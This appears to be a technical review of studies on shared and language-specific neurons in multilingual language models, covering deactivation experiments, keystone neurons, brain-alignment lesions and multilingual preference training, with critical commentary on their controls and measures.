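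where $\lVert v_i\rVert$ is the length of the value vector. The effective score measures whether the neuron pushes the model towards the correct answer $r$. It multiplies the neuron's output by $e_r$, the vector that represents the answer's token in the model's vocabulary:

$$s_i = e_r \cdot a_i v_i$$

Suppose a block has two neurons and the answer's vector is (1, 0). The first neuron has an activation of 3 and the value vector (0, 1), so it supplies 75% of the block's output, but its effective score is 0. The second has an activation of 1 and the value vector (1, 0), so it supplies 25% of the output, but its effective score is 1.

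All-shared neurons contribute the most by the first measure. In the German inference task, they make up less than 30% of neurons but account for 91.6% of the contribution to correct answers. In the fact task, they contribute the least in total because there are so few of them.

These contribution scores partly reflect the definitions. BLOOMZ's activation function never goes below about −0.17, so a non-activated neuron can't contribute much. A neuron just above zero in one language can easily fall below zero in another, which would make it partial-shared. Requiring a neuron to fire in all the languages therefore tends to select strongly active neurons, and strong activation raises the contribution score.

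The effective scores are more ambiguous because all-shared neurons have large direct effects both for and against the correct answer, and these mostly cancel out. In the editing task in English, all-shared neurons had both the highest score, 1.85, and the lowest, −0.94. The highest score was 0.22 for partial-shared neurons and at most 0.04 for the other two types. In Thai, the largest effect of an all-shared neuron was against the correct answer (−0.90, compared with 0.50 in its favour). The average score for all-shared neurons was 0.07 in English and rounded to zero in Russian, Thai and Chinese. The score also doesn't count what later layers do with a neuron's output.

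### Switching off the all-shared neurons

Deactivation is a more direct test. Wang and colleagues set the activations of one type of neuron to zero and measured BLOOMZ's accuracy on the inference task, in per cent:

| Language | All neurons on | All-shared off | Partial-shared off | Specific off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.8 | 16.7 | 52.9 | 53.7 |
| German | 41.8 | 3.5 | 40.4 | 41.7 |
| Spanish | 50.3 | 10.1 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
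| French | 49.0 | 10.0 | 47.6 | 48.9 |
| Russian | 47.6 | 6.6 | 49.2 | 47.4 |
| Thai | 40.9 | 9.0 | 40.3 | 40.6 |
| Turkish | 34.9 | 1.4 | 36.1 | 35.3 |
| Vietnamese | 50.5 | 12.1 | 50.0 | 50.4 |
| Chinese | 51.1 | 14.5 | 50.0 | 49.3 |

The all-shared neurons were 9.85% of the total. Removing a similar number of partial-shared neurons changed little, as did removing between 5% and 25% of neurons at random. Wang and colleagues infer that all-shared neurons are key to producing correct answers.

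They repeated the test on the 7-billion-weight chat version of LLaMA-2, with these results for four of the nine languages:

| Neurons switched off | Share of all neurons | English | German | Thai | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 59.1 | 47.6 | 41.4 | 46.1 |
| All-shared | 22.42% | 3.0 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 4.8 |
| Partial-shared | 17.48% | 59.1 | 48.4 | 42.9 | 48.0 |
| Specific | 4.75% | 59.2 | 47.3 | 41.9 | 46.2 |
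| Non-activated | 55.35% | 30.5 | 13.8 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Random | 25% | 46.1 | 42.4 | 34.5 | 40.7 |
| Random | 55% | 28.7 | 30.2 | 19.0 | 25.0 |

Removing all-shared neurons again did by far the most damage per neuron. But removing the neurons that did not fire was also very harmful, and in eight of the nine languages it did more damage than removing the same share of neurons at random. So a neuron in LLaMA-2 can matter a great deal in a language without firing in it.

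Switching off a random 5% of neurons also cut BLOOMZ's accuracy in Russian on the editing task, from 30.6% to 0.8%. So a large drop in that task after removing the all-shared neurons would be weak evidence that sharing matters.

Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse intervention on the inference task. Where a partial-shared or specific neuron was inactive in some language, they raised its activation to just above zero, which made it an all-shared neuron. Converting both types raised accuracy in eight of the nine languages but lowered it in English, from 53.8% to 52.6%. The average change was a gain of only half a point.

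In the editing task, adding worked examples to the prompt improved the model's answers without visibly changing the proportions of the four neuron types. Neither result suggests that having more all-shared neurons improves accuracy much by itself.

### Accuracy below the level of guessing

The inference task has three possible answers, so a model that guesses at random will be right about a third of the time, as will one that always gives the same answer if the three are equally common. With its all-shared neurons turned off, BLOOMZ was right 3.5% of the time in German and 1.4% in Turkish. Losing the ability to reason can't explain scores this low, because a model that can't reason would still score about 33% if it picked one of the three answers.

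The model probably mostly stopped giving valid answers. If its valid answers in German were no better than guesses, about 10% of its answers were valid (3.5 divided by one third). If they were as accurate as before, about 8% were valid (3.5 divided by 0.418). The accuracy figures are therefore compatible with both a complete loss of reasoning and no loss at all. Reporting the share of valid answers and their accuracy would help to distinguish between the two.

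The random controls don't show whether sharing itself matters, because they match the number of neurons removed but not how active those neurons are. More than half of BLOOMZ's neurons are inactive on a typical input, so a random sample consists largely of neurons that contribute almost nothing. Many partial-shared neurons are also inactive in the language under test. All-shared neurons are by definition active in every language, and they tend to be strongly active. A fairer control would remove neurons that are as active in German as the all-shared neurons but inactive in some other language. If removing them did much less damage than removing all-shared neurons, that would be evidence that sharing matters, and not just activity.

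### Keystone neurons

Research on a much smaller set of neurons shows how easily this kind of collapse can occur. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that are strongly active whatever the task. They define a neuron as a row or column of a weight matrix, in either the attention or the feed-forward blocks.

The researchers gave each model a general-knowledge question, a coding task and two mathematics problems, one of them in Chinese. For each neuron, they averaged the size of its activation over the tokens of the model's response. They kept the neurons that ranked near the top of their weight matrix for all four prompts, then switched off more and more of them, starting with the most active, until the model broke down. They call the resulting set keystone neurons.

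In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 90 of about 1.2 million neurons were enough. These are its scores on four tests, along with its perplexity on web text:

| Neurons switched off | General knowledge | Mathematics | Multilingual mathematics | Coding | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 53.2% | 11.8 |
| 90 keystone neurons | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 522 |
| Same number at random | 70.6% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 54.5% | 11.8 |

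Every other model they tested also scored zero on all four tests without its keystone neurons. The collapse was expected, since they enlarged the set until the model collapsed, but the set was surprisingly small, usually below 0.2% of all neurons.

Without its keystone neurons, Qwen3-8B scored zero on every test. Guessing would score 25% on the general-knowledge test, which offers four options per question, so a score of zero means that the model no longer gives answers that the test can count. The model still predicted text fairly well, as its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5.

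Removing neurons at random has the same effect if enough are removed. In the Llama model, removing a random 1% of neurons lowered the general-knowledge score to 49.7%, removing 3% lowered it to 21.4%, and removing 10% lowered it to zero. Large weights explain only part of the difference between keystone and random neurons. Removing the same number of neurons with the largest weights cut the mathematics score to 29.5% but left general knowledge at 67.6%.

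Ji and colleagues also replaced the keystone neurons' activations with their average over a response, and all four scores still fell to zero, as they had when the neurons were set to zero. The model apparently depends on the exact values that these neurons take from token to token.

BLOOMZ's all-shared neurons may well include keystone neurons, because keystone neurons are strongly active on both English and Chinese prompts and the all-shared test selects for strong activity across languages. If so, a few hundred neurons that the model needs for any output could account for much of the collapse, and the rest of the 9.85% may have mattered little. This is only a conjecture, because Ji and colleagues didn't study BLOOMZ and Wang and colleagues didn't look for keystone neurons. An experimenter could test it by switching off all the all-shared neurons except the most active ones.

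The two studies' findings about stability seem to conflict, but both can be true. Ji and colleagues repeated their search with five separate groups of prompts, and the resulting sets of keystone neurons had an average Jaccard similarity of 74% to 97%, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues found that almost no neuron keeps its type. Keystone neurons are such a tiny fraction of the network that they could be among the few exceptions. The studies also use different measures, since a keystone neuron needs a large activation on average, which can be negative.

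A neuron that the model needs for everything is shared between English and Swahili only in a trivial sense, but it might still be useful for transfer. Ji and colleagues trained only the keystone neurons of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 10,000 mathematics problems, and the model's score on multilingual mathematics rose from 32.2% to 39.6%, about the same as after training the whole model (39.4%). In the 8-billion-parameter model, the score fell slightly, from 77.2% to 76.6%, whereas training the whole model lowered it to 60.8%. So the main benefit in the larger model was avoiding damage rather than transferring new skill to other languages.

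### Comparison with brain recordings

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied what shared components do by removing individual weights rather than whole neurons. They then tested whether the damaged model was worse at predicting the brain activity of people listening to a story.

The recordings came from 112 people: 49 native speakers of English, 35 of Chinese and 28 of French. Each listened to about 100 minutes of *The Little Prince* in their own language while a scanner measured blood flow in the brain, an indirect sign of neural activity. The researchers fed the same text to six models from the LLaMA-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 7 to 14 billion weights. For each small region of each listener's brain, they fitted a linear model that predicts activity from the vectors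 in the language model's last layer. They then measured the correlation between predicted and actual activity on a part of the story not used for fitting.

To find the shared weights, Cui and colleagues trained a copy of each model on novels in each of the three languages. They calculated a weight's importance for a language by multiplying its size by the total size of its gradients, which measure how strongly the training error depends on that weight. They then added each weight's three scores together and set the top 1% of weights in every layer to zero. To find the language-specific weights, they ranked all weights by importance in each language and chose those that ranked much higher in one language than in either of the others.

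A high total score doesn't guarantee that languages share a weight. A weight with scores of 9, 0 and 0 in three languages would rank above one with scores of 2, 2 and 2.

Removing the shared weights reduced the average correlation with brain activity by 60.32%. The drop was greatest in regions known to process language, and it was larger for English and Chinese than for French. Removing language-specific weights had a smaller effect, which was strongest in native speakers of the matching language. Removing the English or French weights also affected listeners of the other language more than it affected Chinese listeners.

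The result for the shared weights has the same weakness as the result for all-shared neurons. Removing the shared weights from Qwen2.5-7B raised its perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.79 million. Assigning equal probability to each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 150,000, so the damaged model predicted text far worse than uniform guessing would. Its vectors would probably be worse at predicting almost anything. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and argue that their random control and the concentration of losses in language regions make purely general damage less likely but don't rule it out. They propose removing different amounts, and comparing models that are equally bad at predicting text but have lost different weights.

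The language-specific results are more informative because those models still worked. General damage would not easily explain why removing the French weights mainly affects predictions for French listeners. But these results are evidence of separation between languages, and all three languages have plenty of training text.

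## Shared neurons in a mathematics model before and after multilingual training

If shared neurons carry a model's English abilities over to other languages, training that improves those languages should leave more neurons shared. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested this on a mathematics model in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*. They sorted the model's feed-forward neurons by how many of ten languages each one fires often in, before and after training the model to answer in other languages as it does in English. After training, fewer neurons fired often in only one or two languages, and more fired often in all ten.

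### Neurons for several languages but not all

Tang and colleagues' entropy score, LAPE, treats a neuron that fires only for Thai and a neuron that fires for Thai, Bengali and Japanese as members of one class, "language-specific". Zhang, Lai and colleagues split that class in two and changed the score:

$$\mathrm{score} = -\sum_k q^k \ln q^k \;-\; \lambda \max_k p^k$$

The first term is LAPE, and $p^k$ is again the neuron's firing rate in language $k$. The subtracted term favours neurons that fire often in at least one language, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Suppose one neuron fires on 60% of tokens in two languages and 2% in two others, while another fires a twentieth as often in each. Both have a LAPE of 0.84. If $\lambda$ is 0.34, their scores are 0.63 and 0.83, so the first neuron, whose score is lower, is more likely to be selected.

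Zhang, Lai and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. For each one, they count the number of languages, $N$, in which its firing rate is among the top 5% of all firing rates. The count determines the class:

- A language-specific neuron has $N = 1$.
- A language-related neuron has $N$ between 2 and 9.
- A general neuron has $N = 10$.

General neurons fire often in every language, so they have high entropy, and the score is designed to exclude them. Zhang, Lai and colleagues identify them by their firing rates alone.

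The firing rates come from worked solutions to mathematics problems, so a neuron that responds to digits or equals signs could count as general simply because those symbols look much the same in all ten languages.

### Four stages from the first layer to the last

The main model is MistralMathOctopus, a version of Mistral with 7 billion weights and 32 layers that its makers fine-tuned on mathematics problems in several languages. Zhao and colleagues had described multilingual processing in three steps: understanding the input, solving the task and producing the output. Zhang, Lai and colleagues divide the output step in two, which gives four stages:

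1. In the early layers, specific and related neurons are most numerous and general neurons are fairly rare.
2. In the middle layers, specific and related neurons nearly disappear and general neurons dominate.
3. In the late layers, specific and related neurons peak again and general neurons reach their lowest number.
4. In the last layer, general neurons are again very common, while the numbers of specific and related neurons move in opposite directions.

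They suggest that general neurons return in the last layer because all ten languages share one vocabulary of tokens.

The pattern at the end of the network also appears in Llama-3.1-8B. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports counts for that model under the same labels, using Wikipedia text in seven languages. Specific neurons fell from 314 in the fourth-last layer to 72 in the last, while related neurons rose from 297 to 504. The early peak is much weaker in this model, with about 4% of the specific and related neurons in the first four layers, compared with 63% in the last five.

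### Training other languages to follow English

The training method is called MAPO, for "multilingual alignment as preference optimization". For Thai, it works like this:

1. The model answers a mathematics question in English, then answers the Thai translation of the question several times.
2. A separate translation model calculates how probable each Thai answer would be as a translation of the English one.
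3. For every pair of Thai answers, the one with the higher probability becomes the preferred answer.
4. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one.

The last step uses direct preference optimization, which minimises the loss

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(Y_w)}{\pi_0(Y_w)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(Y_l)}{\pi_0(Y_l)}\right)$$

$Y_w$ is the preferred answer and $Y_l$ is the other. $\pi$ is the probability the model being trained gives an answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability the original model gave it. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from the original. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability, relative to the original model, than the other answer does.

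The procedure rewards a Thai answer for resembling the English one without checking the arithmetic, so it also rewards a Thai answer that copies a mistake from it. The method can still help because the model is much more accurate in English than in Thai.

Zhang, Lai and colleagues prepared 10,000 pairs of answers for each language and trained the model for 1,000 steps. They tested it on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems translated into many languages. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent before training and after training on different languages. The columns for Chinese alone and for all nine non-English languages come from a longer preprint of the study (2025).

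| Tested in | Before training | Trained on Chinese | Chinese and German | Swahili and Thai | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 43.6 | 49.6 | 46.4 | 48.8 | 49.6 |
| Thai | 53.2 | 58.4 | 55.6 | 58.8 | 60.0 |
| Swahili | 50.4 | 54.8 | 59.2 | 59.2 | 56.4 |
| Japanese | 55.6 | 56.4 | 56.8 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| Chinese | 59.6 | 65.2 | 64.0 | 68.4 | 64.4 |
| Russian | 59.2 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 68.4 | 64.8 |
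| German | 61.2 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 69.2 | 65.2 |
| Spanish | 62.8 | 72.8 | 71.2 | 69.6 | 65.2 |
| French | 56.8 | 68.8 | 69.2 | 70.4 | 61.2 |
| English | 75.6 | 78.4 | 75.2 | 77.6 | 76.4 |
| Average | 57.8 | 64.1 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 62.0 |

Training on Swahili and Thai raised the average from 57.8% to 64.7%. Those two languages gained 7.2 points on average, and the other eight gained 6.8. French gained the most, 13.6 points, although it was not used in the training. Swahili gained 8.8 points whether the model was trained on Swahili and Thai or on Chinese and German.

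The differences between the training mixes are probably noise. One problem is worth 0.4 points, and the standard error of a single score is about 3 points. Training on all nine languages did no better than training on one or two, possibly because each language got fewer of the 1,000 steps.

Training in a few languages clearly improves results in others, but it's less clear what carries over. In their deactivation tests, Zhang, Lai and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the number is right and the answer is in the right language. If they scored this table the same way, some of the gain could come from the model no longer answering French questions in English. The gain was also smaller on MSVAMP, a set of mathematics problems from a different source, where training on Chinese and German raised the average from 64.4% to 66.4%. The score rose 2.3 points in Swahili and fell half a point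 in Thai.

### Neuron counts after training

These are the changes in the number of neurons that fire often in $N$ languages:

| $N$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | −486 | −236 | +62 | +154 | +209 | +161 | +201 | +200 | +171 | +971 |

Zhang, Lai and colleagues conclude that multilingual training encourages the model to develop and use shared neurons in place of language-specific ones. General neurons increased mainly in the middle layers and the last layer.

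A simpler explanation is that neurons fire more often after training. If firing rates rise in every language, a neuron that passed the threshold in one language may now pass it in two or three. That would produce the same losses at low $N$ and gains at high $N$, even if no neuron took on a new role. Multiplying each change by its $N$ and summing gives about 16,000 more cases of a neuron passing the threshold in a language, so these neurons do seem to fire more. A control model trained for as long on English mathematics alone would help distinguish the two explanations.

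The changes are also modest. Measured by overlap, about 96% of specific neurons and 92% of related neurons stayed the same through training.

In a separate analysis of the model trained on Chinese and German, Zhang, Lai and colleagues found that each trained language lost an average of 37 specific neurons and gained 232 related ones. Untrained languages lost an average of 36 and gained 205. The researchers suggest that untrained languages improve because they now share more neurons with the trained ones. The increase in sharing coincides with the improvement, but a general rise in firing would also affect both groups of languages.

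### English has few neurons of its own

Before training, English had 46 specific and 603 related neurons, while the other languages had an average of 613 specific and 2,006 related neurons. These counts may come from a looser selection than 1%, because they imply more than 5,500 specific neurons in total, and 1% of the neurons in a Mistral model of this size is about 4,600. Switching off all the English neurons lowered English accuracy by only one point.

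Zhang, Lai and colleagues attribute this to English's role as the pivot language. In their view, English uses many neurons, but nearly every other language uses them too, so the method labels them as general.

One of the paper's experiments, which involved switching off the English neurons and the general neurons together, allows a rough check. Switching off the English neurons alone does almost nothing, so the damage must come mostly from losing the general ones. English lost 12 points, and the other languages lost between 13 and 24. English therefore does use the general neurons, but it lost less than any other language. If English had no neurons apart from the general ones, it should have lost at least as much as the others.

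### Bengali neurons that Thai needs more

The next table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when Zhang, Lai and colleagues switched off the specific and related neurons of one language at a time.

| Neurons switched off | English | Russian | Chinese | Japanese | Bengali | Thai | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| Russian | 0 | −42 | −2 | −4 | +1 | −7 | +2 |
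| Chinese | −1 | +1 | −38 | −19 | −4 | −15 | +2 |
| Japanese | 0 | +2 | −23 | −53 | −6 | −29 | +6 |
| Bengali | +1 | −10 | −3 | −32 | −36 | −40 | 0 |
| Thai | 0 | −2 | −2 | −20 | −18 | −52 | +2 |
| Swahili | 0 | +2 | −3 | −1 | −1 | −4 | −2 |

Zhang, Lai and colleagues write that removing one language's related neurons has no significant impact on other languages, and infer that each language shares its neurons fairly evenly with many others. The Bengali row contradicts this. Removing the Bengali neurons lowered the Thai score by 40 points and the Japanese score by 32, compared with 36 for Bengali itself. The 2025 preprint made the same claim about perplexity, so the claim may have been carried over from that earlier measure.

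Bengali still lost the largest share of its accuracy, about 83%, because it started lower. Thai also lost a large share, 75%, while Japanese lost 58%.

These experiments have no random control, but the unaffected languages partly serve as one. Removing the Bengali neurons changed the scores in English, Spanish, French, German and Swahili by at most one point, so the removal didn't damage the model as a whole. The experiments are better evidence of sharing than the firing rates, because they show that the model needs the same neurons for several languages but not for others.

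Bengali, Thai and Japanese are unrelated, but none of them uses the Latin alphabet. The languages that do use it lost much less when their own neurons were turned off: 2 points for Swahili, 4 for Spanish, 15 for French and 18 for German. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues applied LAPE to 21 languages in *Language Arithmetics* and also found that neurons specialise more for non-Latin scripts. A possible but untested explanation for the Bengali result is that Bengali, Thai and Japanese text share neurons that assemble bytes into characters, because Mistral's tokenizer splits characters missing from its vocabulary into bytes.

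The Thai score could also fall by 40 points without the model getting worse at mathematics. A correct solution in the wrong language counts as an error, so disabling neurons that only keep the output in Thai would produce the same drop.

For Swahili, a low-resource language, switching off its specific and related neurons lowered the score by only 2 points. Switching off the general neurons along with the English set, which has little effect by itself, lowered it by 16, and switching off the Swahili and general neurons together lowered it by 33. The Swahili neurons may therefore act partly as a backup that matters only when the general neurons are missing.

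### Neurons that fire and neurons that matter

The deactivation results matter because a label based on firing might pick out neurons that the model could do without. Le and Li argue that LAPE does this. In CRANE, they instead select feed-forward neurons by their contribution to the output. They start from the model's output score and work backwards, dividing the score at each layer among the neurons that produced it. This gives each neuron a relevance for every text. They then look for neurons whose relevance is near average for most texts in one language and extreme for a few, but doesn't show this pattern in the other languages.

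They compared this with LAPE and with random selection in LLaMA-2-7B, using one multiple-choice test per language. These are some of the accuracies in per cent:

| Neurons switched off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| Random, same number | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
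| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |

The LAPE neurons for Chinese mattered less for Chinese than randomly chosen neurons did. A random sample includes general neurons that every language uses, which may explain the difference.

Le and Li summarise each set of neurons in a score called LangSpec-F1. It combines precision $P$ and recall $R$, where $\Delta$ is the loss in the target language, $\Delta'$ is the largest loss in any other language and $S$ is the target language's original score:

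$$P = \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + \Delta'}, \qquad R = \frac{\Delta}{S}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

LAPE scored 0.001 for English, 0.034 for Chinese and zero for Vietnamese. In the same order, randomly selected neurons scored 0.127, 0.153 and 0.060, and CRANE scored 0.333, 0.078 and 0.475. CRANE did worse than random selection for Chinese.

This score is a poor measure of selectivity. An intervention that reduced every language's score to zero from the same starting point would have a $P$ of 0.5 and an $R$ of 1, giving an $F_1$ of 0.67, which is higher than any CRANE achieved. LAPE's scores are low because intervening on its neurons did little damage, not because the damage fell on the wrong language. Intervening on its Chinese neurons lowered only the Chinese score.

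The CRANE neurons are not very selective either. Removing the English set lowered scores by 11 points in English, 9 in Vietnamese and 7 in Chinese. Compared with random deactivation, the drop was slightly larger in Vietnamese than in English. In the chat version of the model, removing these neurons lowered the grade for open questions from 8.0 to 5.9 in English and from 7.0 to 3.2 in Vietnamese. So when neurons are selected by contribution instead of firing, English has important neurons, and other languages depend on them too. This supports Zhang, Lai and colleagues' explanation of why English appears to have so few.

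Programming languages show a similar gap between how often a neuron fires and how much it matters. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports that removing LAPE neurons for Python from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its Python performance by 7.7%, while removing neurons chosen partly by gradients lowered it by 82.9%.

Le and Li's objection applies to some of Zhang, Lai and colleagues' labels more than others. Removing only the specific neurons lowered scores by 0 to 9 points in most languages and by 22 in Thai. Removing the related neurons as well lowered scores by up to 53 points. So firing rates can identify neurons that a model needs, at least for writing out solutions in a particular language. The LAPE neurons may have mattered so little in Le and Li's tests because those tests were multiple-choice and didn't require the model to write anything.

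### Negative activations and groups of languages

Both LAPE and the three-class scheme ask only whether an activation is above zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares the full range of values. If $f_k(v)$ describes how often a neuron takes the value $v$ in language $k$, the overlap between two languages is the area under both curves:

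$$S_{k,m} = \int \min\big(f_k(v), f_m(v)\big)\, dv$$

The overlap is 1 if the neuron behaves identically in both languages and 0 if it never takes the same value in both. For example, if its values are spread evenly from 0 to 2 in French and from 1 to 3 in Thai, the overlap is 0.5. LAPE would show almost no difference between the two languages, since nearly every value is positive.

For each neuron, the method splits the languages into the two groups that overlap least and labels the neuron with the smaller group. It keeps the neuron only if every overlap between the groups is low (below about 0.4 in Llama-3.1-8B). In that model, it found 2,972 neurons for single languages and 654 for groups of languages. The table compares the four most common groups with the related neurons that Zhang, Lai and colleagues' method found in the same model.

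| Group | Three-class method | Distribution-aware method |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and Japanese | 407 | 232 |
| French and Spanish | 467 | 129 |
| Indonesian and Vietnamese | 268 | 26 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese | 187 | 78 |

Language-related neurons can therefore also be identified with a different test, but there are far fewer of them. Disabling the smaller groups also did about seven times as much damage per neuron to their languages, so many of the neurons in the larger groups probably contribute little.

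The groups also differ in importance. In Llama-3.1-8B, only the Chinese and Japanese group had a large effect. In SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model that doesn't officially support Indonesian or Vietnamese, the few neurons those two languages share also had a significant effect. The study suggests that a model may depend heavily on a few neurons for languages it supports poorly. If so, low-resource languages could be unusually vulnerable to damage in those neurons.

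This study uses a stricter random control than most. Replacing activations with their averages in other languages shifts some neurons far from their usual values, so the researchers shifted random neurons in the same layers by the same amount. Shifting the single-language neurons raised the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by 1.198 on average, compared with 0.013 for the random neurons.

The results for English are very different from those of Zhang, Lai and colleagues. The method found 188 English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, about as many as for Vietnamese. Around 70% of them have a negative average activation on English text, so LAPE cannot detect them. Their English values are also close to zero, so setting them to zero raised English perplexity by only about 1%. Replacing the activations with their average in other languages instead multiplied perplexity by more than four and lowered the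 English MGSM score by 12 points.

Some of the rise in perplexity may come from the model starting to switch languages. Changing the English neurons with negative averages, along with the neurons of a target language, moved the output from English to the target language in about 75% of cases. But the MGSM score depends only on the final number, not the language around it, so the loss of 12 points shows that the model also got worse at mathematics in English. At least part of the English anomaly therefore comes from counting only positive activations and using zero as the "off" value. This method discards any neuron that behaves alike in all languages, so the results don't show that English shares few neurons.

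### When a domain has neurons of its own

In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) ask why some kinds of text have their own neurons and others don't. They tested two sets of domains in three chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. One set was four school subject areas in English, such as biomedicine and the humanities. The other was English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

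A feed-forward neuron's share for a domain is the average size of its activation in that domain, ignoring the sign, divided by the sum of its averages over the four domains. A neuron that is equally active in all four domains has a share of 25% in each. None of the 939,008 neurons had a share above 60% for a school subject, while between 0.65% and 1.14% did for the languages and code. A simple classifier could identify the subject from a model's activations more than 85% of the time, so the models represent subjects without having neurons specific to them.

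Armstrong and colleagues then switched off the 2% of neurons with the highest share for each domain, after excluding the 0.1% of neurons that are most active overall. That should leave out many of the keystone neurons that Ji and colleagues describe. Compared with switching off random neurons, switching off the Chinese neurons in Mistral multiplied its perplexity by about 5,300 on Chinese and by 1.01 on English. Switching off the neurons for a school subject had no comparable selective effect.

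The sets for different languages had almost no neurons in common. Their Jaccard similarity was below 0.003, compared with about 0.010 for two random sets of this size. This is weak evidence that the languages don't share neurons, because the method itself limits overlap. Each neuron's shares add up to 100%, so a neuron with a high share for Chinese can't also have a high share for Spanish.

Armstrong and colleagues propose that a domain gets its own neurons only if its training text uses distinct tokens. Chinese and English texts use very different tokens, whereas biology and physics texts in English share most of their words. This would fit the small effect of removing Swahili neurons and the large effect of removing Thai ones. But they didn't test the idea by training models on different data, and both of their non-English languages are high-resource.

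They also found that Spanish and Chinese neurons cluster in the last layers rather than at both ends of the network. They attribute this to instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into a chat model. But instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B has relatively few language neurons in its early layers even without it. The early peak that Zhang, Lai and colleagues describe doesn't seem to be typical of all models.

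Their mathematics results bear more directly on what transfers between languages. The table shows accuracy on 150 English word problems, in per cent.

| Neurons switched off | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

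With so few problems, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, but the effect of the code neurons is large in all three models. In Qwen and Mistral, English mathematics depends far more on neurons that favour code than on neurons that favour English. This is consistent with Zhang, Lai and colleagues' view that reasoning mostly takes place outside language-specific neurons. The evidence would be stronger if Armstrong and colleagues had also tested mathematics in Spanish and Chinese.

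CRANE, the distribution-aware method and the activation shares all select neurons that behave differently in different languages. They therefore can't check the largest change that Zhang, Lai and colleagues report, the 971 additional general neurons, which behave similarly across languages. Switching off only the newly general neurons in the trained model would test their effect directly. If they are responsible for the improvement, the Swahili score should fall back towards its original 50.4%, while switching off equally active neurons that were already general should not undo the gain in the same way.

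## Shared neurons in twenty models of different generations

Multilingual training gave one mathematics model more general neurons. In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar change across 20 models from successive generations. In the newer models, a larger share of the neurons involved in language mattered in all six languages tested, and removing those shared neurons did far more damage. The researchers interpret this as the emergence of abstract thought that doesn't belong to any language. They have fairly good evidence for increased sharing but weak evidence for abstract thought.

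### Choosing neurons by the effect of removing them

The method comes from Zhao and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the newer study. A neuron is again any row or column of a weight matrix, and the test measures how much the output changes without it. For an input $x$, a neuron $n$ passes if

$$\lVert M(x) - M_{-n}(x) \rVert \ge \sigma$$

$M(x)$ is the model's output vector, $M_{-n}(x)$ is the output with the neuron's weights set to zero, and $\sigma$ is a fixed threshold. A neuron is "language-related" for Swahili if it passes the test on every Swahili sentence in the sample.

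Removing a million neurons one at a time would take too long, so both groups instead calculate the change in the output of the neuron's own layer. For a feed-forward neuron and a single token, this change is $|a_i|\,\lVert v_i\rVert$, the size of its activation times the length of its value vector. This is also the numerator of Wang and colleagues' contribution score. So among feed-forward neurons, the removal test mostly finds those that add a large vector to their layer's output. Later layers may amplify that vector or make no use of it.

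Chen and colleagues call a neuron shared if it is language-related in all six languages. A language's exclusive neurons are all of its language-related neurons that are not shared. The shared neuron ratio is the number of shared neurons divided by the average number of exclusive neurons per language.

A second score compares how much the two groups matter. For each language, the researchers remove the shared neurons and record the rise in perplexity, then do the same with that language's exclusive neurons. The importance of the shared neurons is the ratio of the two rises, each divided by the number of neurons removed:

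$$I_k = \frac{\Delta \mathrm{PPL}^{k}_{\text{shared}} \,/\, N_{\text{shared}}}{\Delta \mathrm{PPL}^{k}_{\text{exclusive}} \,/\, N^{k}_{\text{exclusive}}}, \qquad \text{language-agnostic score} = \ln\left(1 + \bar{I}\right)$$

$\bar{I}$ is the average of $I_k$ over the languages. If a shared neuron and an exclusive neuron do equal damage, $\bar{I}$ is 1 and the score is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If a shared neuron does three times as much damage, the score is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Chen and colleagues call shared neurons "language-agnostic" when they do much more damage than exclusive ones.

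### Changes between generations

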